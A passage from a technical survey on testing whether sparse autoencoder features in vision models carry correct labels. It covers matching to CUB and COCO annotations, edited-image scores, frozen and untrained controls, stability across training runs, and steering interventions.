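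The two models may still share misconceptions, since both learned from large collections of images and text. A judge can also do well by using knowledge that has little to do with the picture. In a test with paired images, text alone was enough to score 59 to 63% on fine-grained datasets. Replacing the judge would be more informative than replacing the writer, but Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout to keep their scores comparable.

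People would be the best replacement for the model that predicts activations from a label. The survey by Chiaburu and colleagues comes close to doing this. On the water feature, Gemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true activations, while participants' predictions averaged 0.63. But each participant worked from their own description, so the survey didn't test whether a person could predict the feature from Gemma's sentence as well as Gemma did.

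## Tests against human annotations, edited images and untrained autoencoders

Some image datasets include human annotations of what each picture shows. In CUB, annotators marked bird photographs for 312 attributes, such as crown colour or breast pattern. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture. Researchers can compare a feature's activations directly with these annotations, so nobody has to judge whether a label fits.

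Klotz and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on one vector per image from CLIP or DINOv2. They used four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and six sizes, from 128 to 4,096 features. For each attribute, they looked for the feature that fits it best, and the attribute's name serves as that feature's label. This rules out a labelling model's poor choice of words as the cause of a low score, though a bad annotation could still cause one.

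### Matching features to attributes

The first step is to turn each feature into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every image where the feature's activation is above zero. The annotations give each attribute a similar list. The simplest match for an attribute is the feature whose list has the highest F1 score against the attribute's list.

A single feature may match an attribute poorly even if the SAE represents that attribute well, because of feature splitting and absorption. For water, an SAE might have separate features for ponds, rivers and the sea, or a general water feature that stays inactive on waterfalls because another feature covers them.

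Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each attribute with a small group of features. The group counts as active if at least one member is. They build it as follows:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the images with the attribute.
2. Set aside the images with the attribute that this feature already covers.
3. Choose the feature that best fits those that remain, and repeat.
4. Stop when another feature would not raise the group's F1 score, or when the group has three members.

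Suppose there are eight images and the first four have the attribute:

| | Images 1 to 8 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 11110000 | – | – |
| Feature A | 11000000 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Feature B | 00111000 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| A or B | 11111000 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Feature C | 11111100 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

If the SAE has only features A and B, the procedure chooses A first, because it covers half of the images with the attribute without a false alarm. It then adds B, which covers the remaining images, 3 and 4, but has a false alarm on image 5. The group has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.89, well above that of either feature alone.

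Feature C shows how the procedure can go wrong. It covers all four images but has two false alarms. By F1 it would be the first choice, and since no images would then remain to be covered, the procedure would stop at 0.80. To avoid this, one can choose the members by a score that gives more weight to precision. For precision $P$ and recall $R$, it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

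With $\beta = 0.5$, feature A beats C, and the group of A and B reaches 0.89. On real SAEs, groups chosen by F0.5 tended to have the highest matching scores. Taking the features with the best individual scores worked much worse, because those features were often redundant. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16 above an untrained SAE, compared with 0.40 for groups of up to ten built step by step.

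The "at least one" rule can repair splitting and absorption, but it can't combine features that are only meaningful together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group of these two would also be active on a striped wing or a plain belly. To pick out striped bellies, the rule would have to require both features to be active. The paper's printed formula for the overall score uses the symbol for "and", but its algorithm and other formulas use "or". With "and", the group in the earlier example would never be active and would score zero.

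### Checking names chosen in advance

Klotz and colleagues chose names in their matching after consulting the annotations. In a small test of DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues named the features before consulting them. They used SUN Attributes, a collection of scenes that people had marked for 102 attributes, and applied their usual labelling method with the 102 attribute names as the vocabulary. They then discarded features that were far from every name and merged those with the same name, taking the highest activation in each merged set. They used a separate set of images to choose an activation threshold for each attribute, above which it counted as present.

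They scored each image by the Jaccard index, the number of correctly predicted attributes divided by the number that were either predicted or true:

$$J = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

The average was 18.3%. For an image with as many predicted attributes as true ones, that score means about 31% of the predictions were right. CLIP without an SAE did better, at 22.0%, when Rao and colleagues compared each image directly with the attribute names and chose the thresholds in the same way. For comparison, they cite a score of 15.7% that CDM's designers reported in a similar test.

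This tests DN-CBM's labels more directly than classification accuracy does, and the result is modest. The SAE may have lacked features for many of the 102 attributes, and the features it did have may have been mislabelled. The score doesn't separate these causes. The paper also gives no result for randomly assigned names, which would show how much of the 18.3% comes from the labels.

### Changing one attribute of an image

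A feature can match an attribute because the two usually occur together. The four images that most strongly activated one of the features Klotz and colleagues matched with "sports ball" in COCO were all tennis pictures. Two clearly showed a ball, but one had neither a ball nor the annotation, so the feature probably responds to tennis.

To expose such cases, they made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They prompted the image generator Flux2 to change that attribute in a photograph and leave everything else unchanged. For birds, they also gave it a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast to replace a plain one. The resulting set, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For everyday scenes, they only removed objects, because adding them could produce implausible pictures, such as a car in a kitchen. That set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs covering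 79 of the 80 kinds of object.

The edits often failed. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the COCO pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because some of the object remained. People reviewed every pair in the final synCOCO, but in synCUB they reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. A later blind sample suggested that about one in ten of the unflagged synCUB pairs was faulty.

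The test then compares the matched groups before and after the edit. If the group is inactive before and active after, the change is 1. The opposite change is −1, and no change is 0. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change for groups matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for groups matched to the attribute it removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

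$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose ten edits change a plain breast to a spotted one. The group for "spotted" becomes active in six pairs and inactive in one, and doesn't change in three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. The group for "plain" becomes inactive in four pairs and doesn't change in the rest, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.4. The score is 0.9 out of a maximum of 2. On synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero and the maximum is 1.

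The right edit for testing the water feature labelled "duck" removes the duck and leaves the pond. The feature stays active, so it adds 0 to the score, whereas a feature that responds to ducks would add 1.

The score ignores changes in activation strength. A feature whose activation falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged, and a group that is already active can't count as responding to an addition. Klotz and colleagues chose this because they think a feature that distinguishes several concepts by its strength hasn't separated them well enough. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strength, but its groups generally responded less well to the edits.

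A high score could also come from features that change whenever the image does. To check this, they measured how often the groups for unedited attributes switched on or off. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider both figures low, but 21% is not negligible for edits that should change only one part of a bird. Some of these switches may be due to features that several attributes share. If one feature for yellow belongs to the groups for yellow crowns and yellow throats, an edit to the crown can change both groups.

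### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

For all four designs, groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did, but they still scored well below linear probes trained on the annotations, with one probe per attribute. The backbone's vectors therefore contain information about these attributes that no small group of SAE features captures.

The effect of dictionary size depended on the design and the test. With CLIP on birds, the matching score peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK SAEs and at 256 for Matryoshka SAEs. Their responses to edits followed a similar pattern. For TopK SAEs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off for all designs. Responses to edits got worse beyond that point for TopK and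 BatchTopK, and at 4,096 features for JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall.

A larger dictionary offers more candidates for each attribute, and some will match only because they respond to something that appears with it. Klotz and colleagues conclude something similar about the large TopK SAEs, whose matches they regard as statistical rather than causal. Another explanation is that the features become narrower. A feature for spotted breasts on thrushes may stay inactive when the generator adds spots to a gull. The label "spotted breast" would then be true of the images that activate the feature, but too broad. TAPAScore doesn't distinguish this case from the first, in which the label names the wrong attribute.

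Across all designs and sizes, SAEs with better matching scores also tended to respond better to edits of bird images. On COCO, matching scores and responses to edits were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features. A good match with annotations is therefore not enough to predict how an SAE will respond to an edit.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but I would not apply their numbers to other SAEs. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and the reconstructions of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs got worse on test images as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. DN-CBM learned its 8,192 features from a far larger collection. Some of the best dictionaries also had only 256 or 512 features, while CLIP's vector has at least 768 numbers. The theory of superposition calls for more features than the vector has numbers. With DINOv2,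 the decline at large sizes was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded to bird edits best at the largest sizes.

### Untrained and random controls

A score is evidence of what an SAE learned in training only if an untrained SAE scores clearly worse. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with a TopK SAE with its random initial weights and with randomly drawn activations. These baselines serve the same purpose as the random-word controls for bottleneck models.

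TAPAScore fell to nearly zero in both controls, and the matching scores dropped clearly. Three other measures did not separate trained from untrained SAEs reliably:

- The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed on either dataset.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to relate features to attributes, changed little on birds but did separate them on COCO.
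- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the backbone's space remain close in the SAE's, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

The last result may occur because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained encoder can keep similar images together without having learned anything. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the first two measures were designed for single features, so their averages may be an unfair test.

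Under matching, the score of an untrained SAE rises steadily with its size, because the more random features it has, the more likely one is to fit an attribute by luck. The comparisons between sizes therefore use each trained SAE's score minus that of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

A completely untrained SAE is a weak baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used stronger ones in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training SAEs on language models while keeping one part random. In the first version, the dictionary vectors stayed fixed. In the second, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

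The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
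|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary vectors fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model write a label for each of 200 features, and had a second copy use the label to predict which texts activate the feature. Half of the test texts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the version with nearly random dictionary vectors. They conclude that passing the usual tests is not enough evidence of a meaningful decomposition.

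This conclusion is sound for the tests, but it doesn't show that the labels were false. In the version that scored 88%, the encoder could learn freely, so a label written from activating texts could be accurate even if the dictionary vector was poor. When the encoder's directions were random, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 70%. That is more than one might expect from random directions, but far fewer than in a trained SAE.

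The "nearly random" dictionary vectors were also less constrained than their name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a meaningful one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is high. The argument is weaker under a stricter required cosine of 0.95, which limits the vector's cosine with a meaningful direction to about 0.3. Probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68 under that limit.

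The results are more worrying for methods that label a feature with the word nearest its dictionary vector, as DN-CBM does. A feature whose vector has barely changed in training could be active on exactly the right images and still get an arbitrary label. One could test this by freezing the dictionary vectors of an SAE for CLIP and checking its labels against annotations.

For image models, Korznikov and colleagues compared features only by eye, using images that activate trained and random SAEs at four layers of CLIP. Some trained features at two layers were clearer than the random ones, but many at the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' controls did not include partly frozen SAEs, so it is unknown whether TAPAScore would distinguish them from fully trained ones.

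#### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right directions by using artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known directions into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 directions present in each vector, and trained SAEs with the correct size and sparsity. When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a direction as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

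When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK's advantage may be specific to the artificial data, because on Gemma its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. For labels, the bias towards common directions matters more than the ranking of the designs, because an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still have no feature for a rare property that determines a particular prediction.

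### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an SAE recovers the properties that a network uses, a second training run should recover them too. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by dictionary vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

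For the small language model Pythia 160M, two SAE training runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

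Many of the features without a counterpart could still be described well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had higher-scoring labels.

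For image models, Fel and colleagues' Archetypal SAE made the dictionary vectors much more similar across runs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites later work by Brzozowski and Chung that traces this stability to how the method initialises its dictionary and to the metric used to measure it. If so, two runs may agree partly because they start from the same initialisation, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they have found something in the backbone.

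#### Whether matching features do the same thing

Similar directions are not enough to make two features interchangeable, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore removed a feature from the backbone's activations, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the effects on the backbone's output. If the first removal changes the output by $\delta$ and the second by $\delta'$, the error is

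$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but half as much would just pass.

Li trained five SAEs in each setting and tested 2,560 pairs. A close match in the table means that both cosines were above 0.7:

| Backbone and SAE | Close match | Nearly the same effect |
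|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 6,144 features | 51% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 79% | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 52% | 41% |

Halving the number of features at layer 11 of DINOv2 made the SAEs much more stable, in line with what Paulo and Belrose found for language models. Li also shuffled the partners among the features in three of the SAE settings from the main test: layer 6, the half-size SAE and SigLIP (an image and text model similar to CLIP). No shuffled pair passed, so the agreement depends on which features are paired. But even in the best setting, almost a third of the features had no single partner that did the same thing. Replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the other SAE's features added only a few passes.

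### What an unstable feature means for its label

A label describes one feature in one SAE. If that feature is active on water and nothing else, "water" is the right label, even if a second training run doesn't produce the feature. The tests in the previous section, including the autointerpretability score, measure whether labels are correct in this sense, but not whether features are stable across training runs.

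SAEs from different training runs can lead a reader to different conclusions about the classifier. Suppose the first SAE has a water feature that adds 1.6 to the score for "mallard". A second might instead have separate features for ponds and rivers, and a third might have one for ducks on water. For the same photograph, the three explanations would begin with "water", "pond" and "duck on water". All three labels could be accurate, but only the third explanation suggests that the bird itself mattered, and a reader could not tell from it that another run would have given a different answer.

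Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. "Water raised the score" then describes one such division, and it is more credible if several training runs produce a water feature with a similar contribution. Someone who relies on an explanation could retrain the SAE a few times and report which of its features recur, although this takes several times as much computation.

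A feature that recurs across runs can still have the wrong label. If the training photographs nearly always show ducks on water, every run may produce the same water feature, and the same labelling method may call it "duck" every time. Li planned to test whether matching features keep the same name from one run to the next, but could name too few features from the available object annotations to find out.

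### What nobody thought to annotate

The main objection to all tests of this kind is that annotations cover only what people thought to record. CUB's attributes describe the colours, shapes and patterns of birds' body parts, so a feature that responds perfectly to water has no attribute to match. It may stay unmatched or, worse, become the best match for a bill shape that is common among waterbirds. Editing the bill would expose that false match, because the water would remain and the feature would not change, but no edit in synCUB could confirm that "water" is the right label.

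The matching score also leaves most features untested. It is an average over attributes, so features that match no attribute don't lower it. With 312 attributes and at most three features for each, at most 936 features can count toward the score. In an SAE with 4,096 features, that leaves out at least 77% of them. With COCO's 80 objects, it leaves out at least 94%. A high score shows that the SAE has good features for the listed attributes, but it is no reason to trust the labels of its other features.

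Even for attributes on the list, annotations can be wrong or too specific. Klotz and colleagues show the four strongest images for features matched with orange upperparts, and three lacked the annotation because the orange was on the bird's underside. "Orange" would have been a good label, but the list only includes it combined with a body part. For striped breasts, some of the disagreement came from the annotations, including one that was clearly wrong. For purple underparts, none of the four images showed the attribute, probably because too few birds in the collection have it for the SAE to learn a feature. The mismatches for orange upperparts and striped breasts count against features that a person could easily name.

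Incomplete annotations are arguably still better than none, and their gaps are at least visible. Using them also avoids the risk that a language model writes a false label and then confirms it. Klotz and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to generate longer lists of attributes, which would close some gaps but reintroduce that risk. Edited images partly avoid this trade-off, because an edit needs only one proposed label instead of a complete list. For example, someone who suspects that a feature responds to water can test this by removing the pond from an image and leaving the duck.

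This still requires someone to suspect water. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a list of concepts is incomplete. Its example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the two poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but going deeper shortens both distances, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

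The method looks for the same kind of contradiction between two named concepts in a CBM and one unnamed SAE feature. If the two concepts point in opposite directions but the feature is aligned with both, or opposed to both, the feature may represent something missing from the list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues use a measure of alignment that gives weight only to directions that affect the classifier's prediction. In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, this measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish them. The method could pick out a few of the thousands of features that match no annotation, but a person would still have to work out that the one it found represents depth.

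## Tests that change the feature itself

Most of the tests described so far leave the model unchanged and compare a feature's activations with a label, a human annotation or an edited photograph. A researcher can also change the feature inside the model, by setting it to zero or raising it, and see how the output changes. The output may be a class, a word from a language model or a picture decoded from the altered activations.

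### Removing concepts from a classifier

Rao and colleagues ran such a test on their DN-CBM, which uses five features for each class to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs from the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every landbird has land behind it and every waterbird has water. The test photographs include landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, and a classifier that has learned to rely on the background will fail on these.

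They sorted the ten features into bird and non-bird concepts by reading their labels. For landbirds, "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" counted as birds, and "forest" and "clic" did not. For waterbirds, only "gull" and "ducks" counted as birds. Removing one group or the other changed the accuracy as follows:

| Test photographs | All ten features | Only bird features | Only non-bird features |
|---|---|---|---|
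| All | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

Keeping only the bird features improved accuracy where the background is misleading and lowered it by less than two points elsewhere. With only the non-bird features, the classifier did much worse than guessing on the two unfamiliar combinations of bird and background, as expected if it relied on the background.

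With only bird features, the classifier still recognised waterbirds less accurately on land than on water, but the gap fell from 36 points to 20. The remaining gap may exist because the features labelled "gull" and "ducks" respond partly to water, or because CLIP encodes a gull less clearly when the gull is in a wood.

### Why some effect is certain

In DN-CBM the class score is a weighted sum of feature activations. Setting feature $j$ to zero therefore changes the score of class $c$ by exactly

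$$\Delta s_c = -\,\omega_{cj}\, z_j$$

Every active feature with a non-zero weight has such an effect, whatever its label. The prediction changes if the effect is larger than the margin between the two leading classes. In the earlier example, "mallard" beat "gadwall" by 2.0 to 1.9, and "green head" contributed 0.3. If "green head" has no weight for "gadwall", zeroing it would change the prediction to "gadwall", even though the label is correct and the bird has a green head.

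The Waterbirds result is evidence about labels because the labels determined which features to remove. If the labels had been arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect the bird-named features to do better on unfamiliar backgrounds. But the test is coarse, because a label only had to indicate whether its feature was about birds, and even "clic", which describes nothing, put its feature in a plausible group. The paper reports only the split by name and its reverse. There are just 100 ways to keep three landbird features and two waterbird features, so trying them all would have shown how unusual the improvement was.

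A wrong label could have made the result visibly worse here. If the water feature had the label "duck", a user would have kept it as a bird concept, and the classifier would have continued to use the water.

De Santis and colleagues give a smaller example for M-CBM. Their model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that one concept to zero corrected the prediction. A doctor who can see that the nests aren't there would find this useful. But it is a single case, and removing the main reason for a wrong answer will often change the answer. The zeroed value was the output of M-CBM's new detector, so the example doesn't test the SAE feature that the label came from.

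Zero can mean different things in the two models. An SAE feature at zero is inactive, which is its normal state on most images. M-CBM's class layer uses standardised scores, which average zero over the training images. A score of zero for nests therefore means that they are about as evident as in an average training image, not that they are absent.

Changing a feature deeper inside a network is not certain to affect the class. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected SAE features within CLIP's image encoder. This improved performance on Waterbirds, on the face dataset CelebA and on typographic attacks, in which writing in the picture misleads the model. Suppression worked best in the middle layers. By their measures, only 10 to 15% of SAE features and of CLIP's own units could steer the output precisely, but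 the SAEs had thousands more steerable features than CLIP had steerable units.

### Does activating a feature produce its label?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 features of one SAE in two ways. They had trained the SAE on a late CLIP layer's activations for ImageNet photographs. The interpretability score measures how well a feature's label fits its activations. CLIP-Dissect compares the activations with 1,197 concepts and picks the most similar one as the label, and that similarity is the score.

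The steerability score measures what the feature does when activated. Kulkarni and colleagues gave the multimodal model LLaVA a blank white picture and asked it to say in exactly one word what the picture showed. They set the feature to a fixed high value in every part of the image and passed the SAE's output to LLaVA's language model. The score is the similarity between the answer and the feature's label, measured by a text-embedding model.

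| | Steerability below average | Steerability above average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability below average | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Interpretability above average | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Only 18.84% of features were above average on both scores. The share is low partly because this standard excludes features that work but score below average. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead required a feature to steer better than the average for CLIP's own units, the share rose to 29.14%.

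Of the features tested, 38.7% were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average on both, which is close to the actual 18.84%. How well a label fits a feature's activations therefore barely predicts whether activating the feature will make LLaVA produce that label.

On average, deleting a feature that scored low on both increased the reconstruction error about four times as much as deleting one that scored high on both, even though Kulkarni and colleagues describe the low-scoring features as largely inactive. An explanation that uses only the high-scoring features could therefore leave out much of what the SAE reconstructs.

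#### Both scores depend on the same label

Suppose CLIP-Dissect labels the water feature "duck" because most of the pictures that activate it show ducks. The interpretability score could still be high. Activating the feature might make LLaVA answer "water", which is what the feature represents, but the steerability score would be low because the answer doesn't match "duck". Kulkarni and colleagues interpret high interpretability with low steerability as a clear concept that has little influence on the output. That would be wrong here, because the feature strongly influences the output but has a false label.

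Some of the printed examples show how much depends on wording. Activating a discarded feature labelled "floral design" made LLaVA answer "flower", and activating another labelled "stone circle" made it answer "circle". Both answers are close to the labels, but a one-word answer could not have matched either label in full.

The interpretability score is the similarity between a feature and the best label on the list, so a feature with an obvious meaning gets a low score if the list lacks the right word. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the reliability of CLIP-Dissect, and they expect better vision-language models to improve it.

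They avoided part of the dependence in tests with UnCLIP, which generates a new image from an encoded one. They compared the generated image with the 16 images that activate the feature most, so the steerability score needed no label. The share of features above average on both scores was even lower, at 11.88%. However, activating an SAE feature sometimes made UnCLIP produce noise, which would lower the steerability score even for a feature with a clear meaning.

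Steerability also seems to depend as much on the model that receives the activations as on the concept. Across 1,329 concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues had built into SAEs for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the two steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, so the features compared are not identical. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to assume that a feature that steers LLaVA will have the same meaning in a bird classifier.

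*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses the same kind of intervention to write labels rather than check them. It activates one feature in the image encoder on an empty picture and asks the language model what it "sees". The explanations improved with larger language models. The best came from a hybrid that also uses the images that activate the feature most strongly, which makes sense if those images and steering provide different information.

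### Missing concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues also used CLIP-Dissect to check which concepts their SAE represents. They counted a concept as present if it was the label of at least one feature. The SAE covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts used for the first analysis, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet photographs and had far more features than either list had entries. It covered 28% of the 20,000 most common English words.

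This method can make a concept seem missing when it isn't. Each feature gets only one label, so if "lake" fits every water feature slightly better than "water" does, "water" counts as missing. Common English words also include many synonyms and words for things that nobody can photograph. The method can also make the opposite error, because a concept counts as present even if the only feature with its label was labelled wrongly. The percentages for the two ImageNet lists are more worrying than the figure for common words, since the concepts on those lists are at least supposed to help recognise ImageNet classes.

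### Combining an SAE with a concept bottleneck

To fill such gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues combined the SAE with a supervised bottleneck in a model they call CB-SAE:

1. They add the two scores for each feature, keep about 30,000 features with the highest totals and delete the rest.
2. They take a list of concepts that the user wants and remove those that the remaining features already cover.
3. For each concept left on the list, they add one unit with its own encoder and decoder weights.
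4. They train these weights, without changing the remaining SAE features, to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost in step 1 and to match CLIP's scores for the named concepts. A further loss requires that encoding the reconstructed activation again gives matching concept scores.

The last condition is meant to make the new concepts steerable, because a decoder that doesn't write a concept into the activation will fail it. On LLaVA, the average scores were:

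| | Interpretability | Steerability, all other features at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Remaining features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting features. The remaining SAE features alone score almost the same as the whole CB-SAE, but they were selected using the same kinds of score, so they had to score well. The added concepts have the highest interpretability score, but they were trained to match one CLIP model and CLIP-Dissect scored them using another, so any mistake the two models share would raise the score.

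The more independent results are modest but positive. The monosemanticity score, which uses no labels, rose from 0.517 to 0.556. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with reconstructed activations was 73.78%, compared with 74.07% for the original SAE, so losing more than half of the features reduced accuracy only slightly once the new concepts were in place.

As in any CBM, the added units may not detect the concepts they are named after. A bottleneck trained on the full list without any SAE features had a higher interpretability score (0.308) and slightly lower steerability scores (0.238 and 0.232) than CB-SAE. On these measures, the advantage of keeping the SAE is fairly small. The SAE's main benefit is that it can contain concepts that aren't on the list.

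### Keeping the SAE's error out of the test

A simple way to change a feature is to edit its activation and replace the model's activation vector with the SAE's new reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even if the feature has no effect.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. If they multiply the activation of feature $j$ by $\gamma$, the new vector for an image patch is

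$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, z_j\, d_j$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 amplify it. The SAE's error remains in $x$, as before.

In the mallard example, the score was 2.0, of which water contributed 1.6 and the unreconstructed remainder contributed 0.3. Removing the water feature with this formula lowers the score to 0.4. Using the edited reconstruction alone would lower it to 0.1, and the extra drop of 0.3 would wrongly count as an effect of water.

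In practice, losses from reconstruction can be larger than that. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, without training it on the classes. Replacing CLIP's final activation with an SAE's reconstruction cut accuracy from 56.6% to 36.3%. When they instead amplified the active features and added only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation, accuracy rose to 58.1%.

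That gain is not evidence that the features have meaningful labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified all active features by the same factor, and they show that the result, before they rescale it to its original length, equals

$$x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, the last term is zero and the individual features have dropped out of the formula. What remains moves the image away from $b_{\text{pre}}$, which is roughly the average activation, and so exaggerates whatever is unusual about it. If the reconstruction is poor, the last term can do harm. One SAE trained on three other datasets lowered CLIP's accuracy on aircraft photographs from 24.9% to 18.6%. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skip the change for images that the SAE reconstructs badly.

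### Turning the changed feature back into a picture

Gu and colleagues feed the altered patch vectors into a decoder that produces an image from them, because a different class or a one-word answer doesn't show which visual property has changed. They compare an image made with the feature reduced to one made with it increased. To limit unwanted changes, they edit only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation.

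In one example, the images that activated a bird feature most strongly all showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the position of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents the tail's colour.

To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues built a test from pairs of real photographs. The two photographs in a pair are very similar according to the backbone, but one activates the feature much more strongly than the other. An evaluator, the multimodal model GPT-5.6-Terra, receives some evidence about the feature and has to pick the photograph with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each combination of dataset and backbone, the test has 1,000 features with five pairs each. The backbones are DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and the table combines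 two bird datasets and one of cars:

| Evidence for the evaluator | Birds and cars | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence label | 59–63% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Most strongly activating images | 61–67% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
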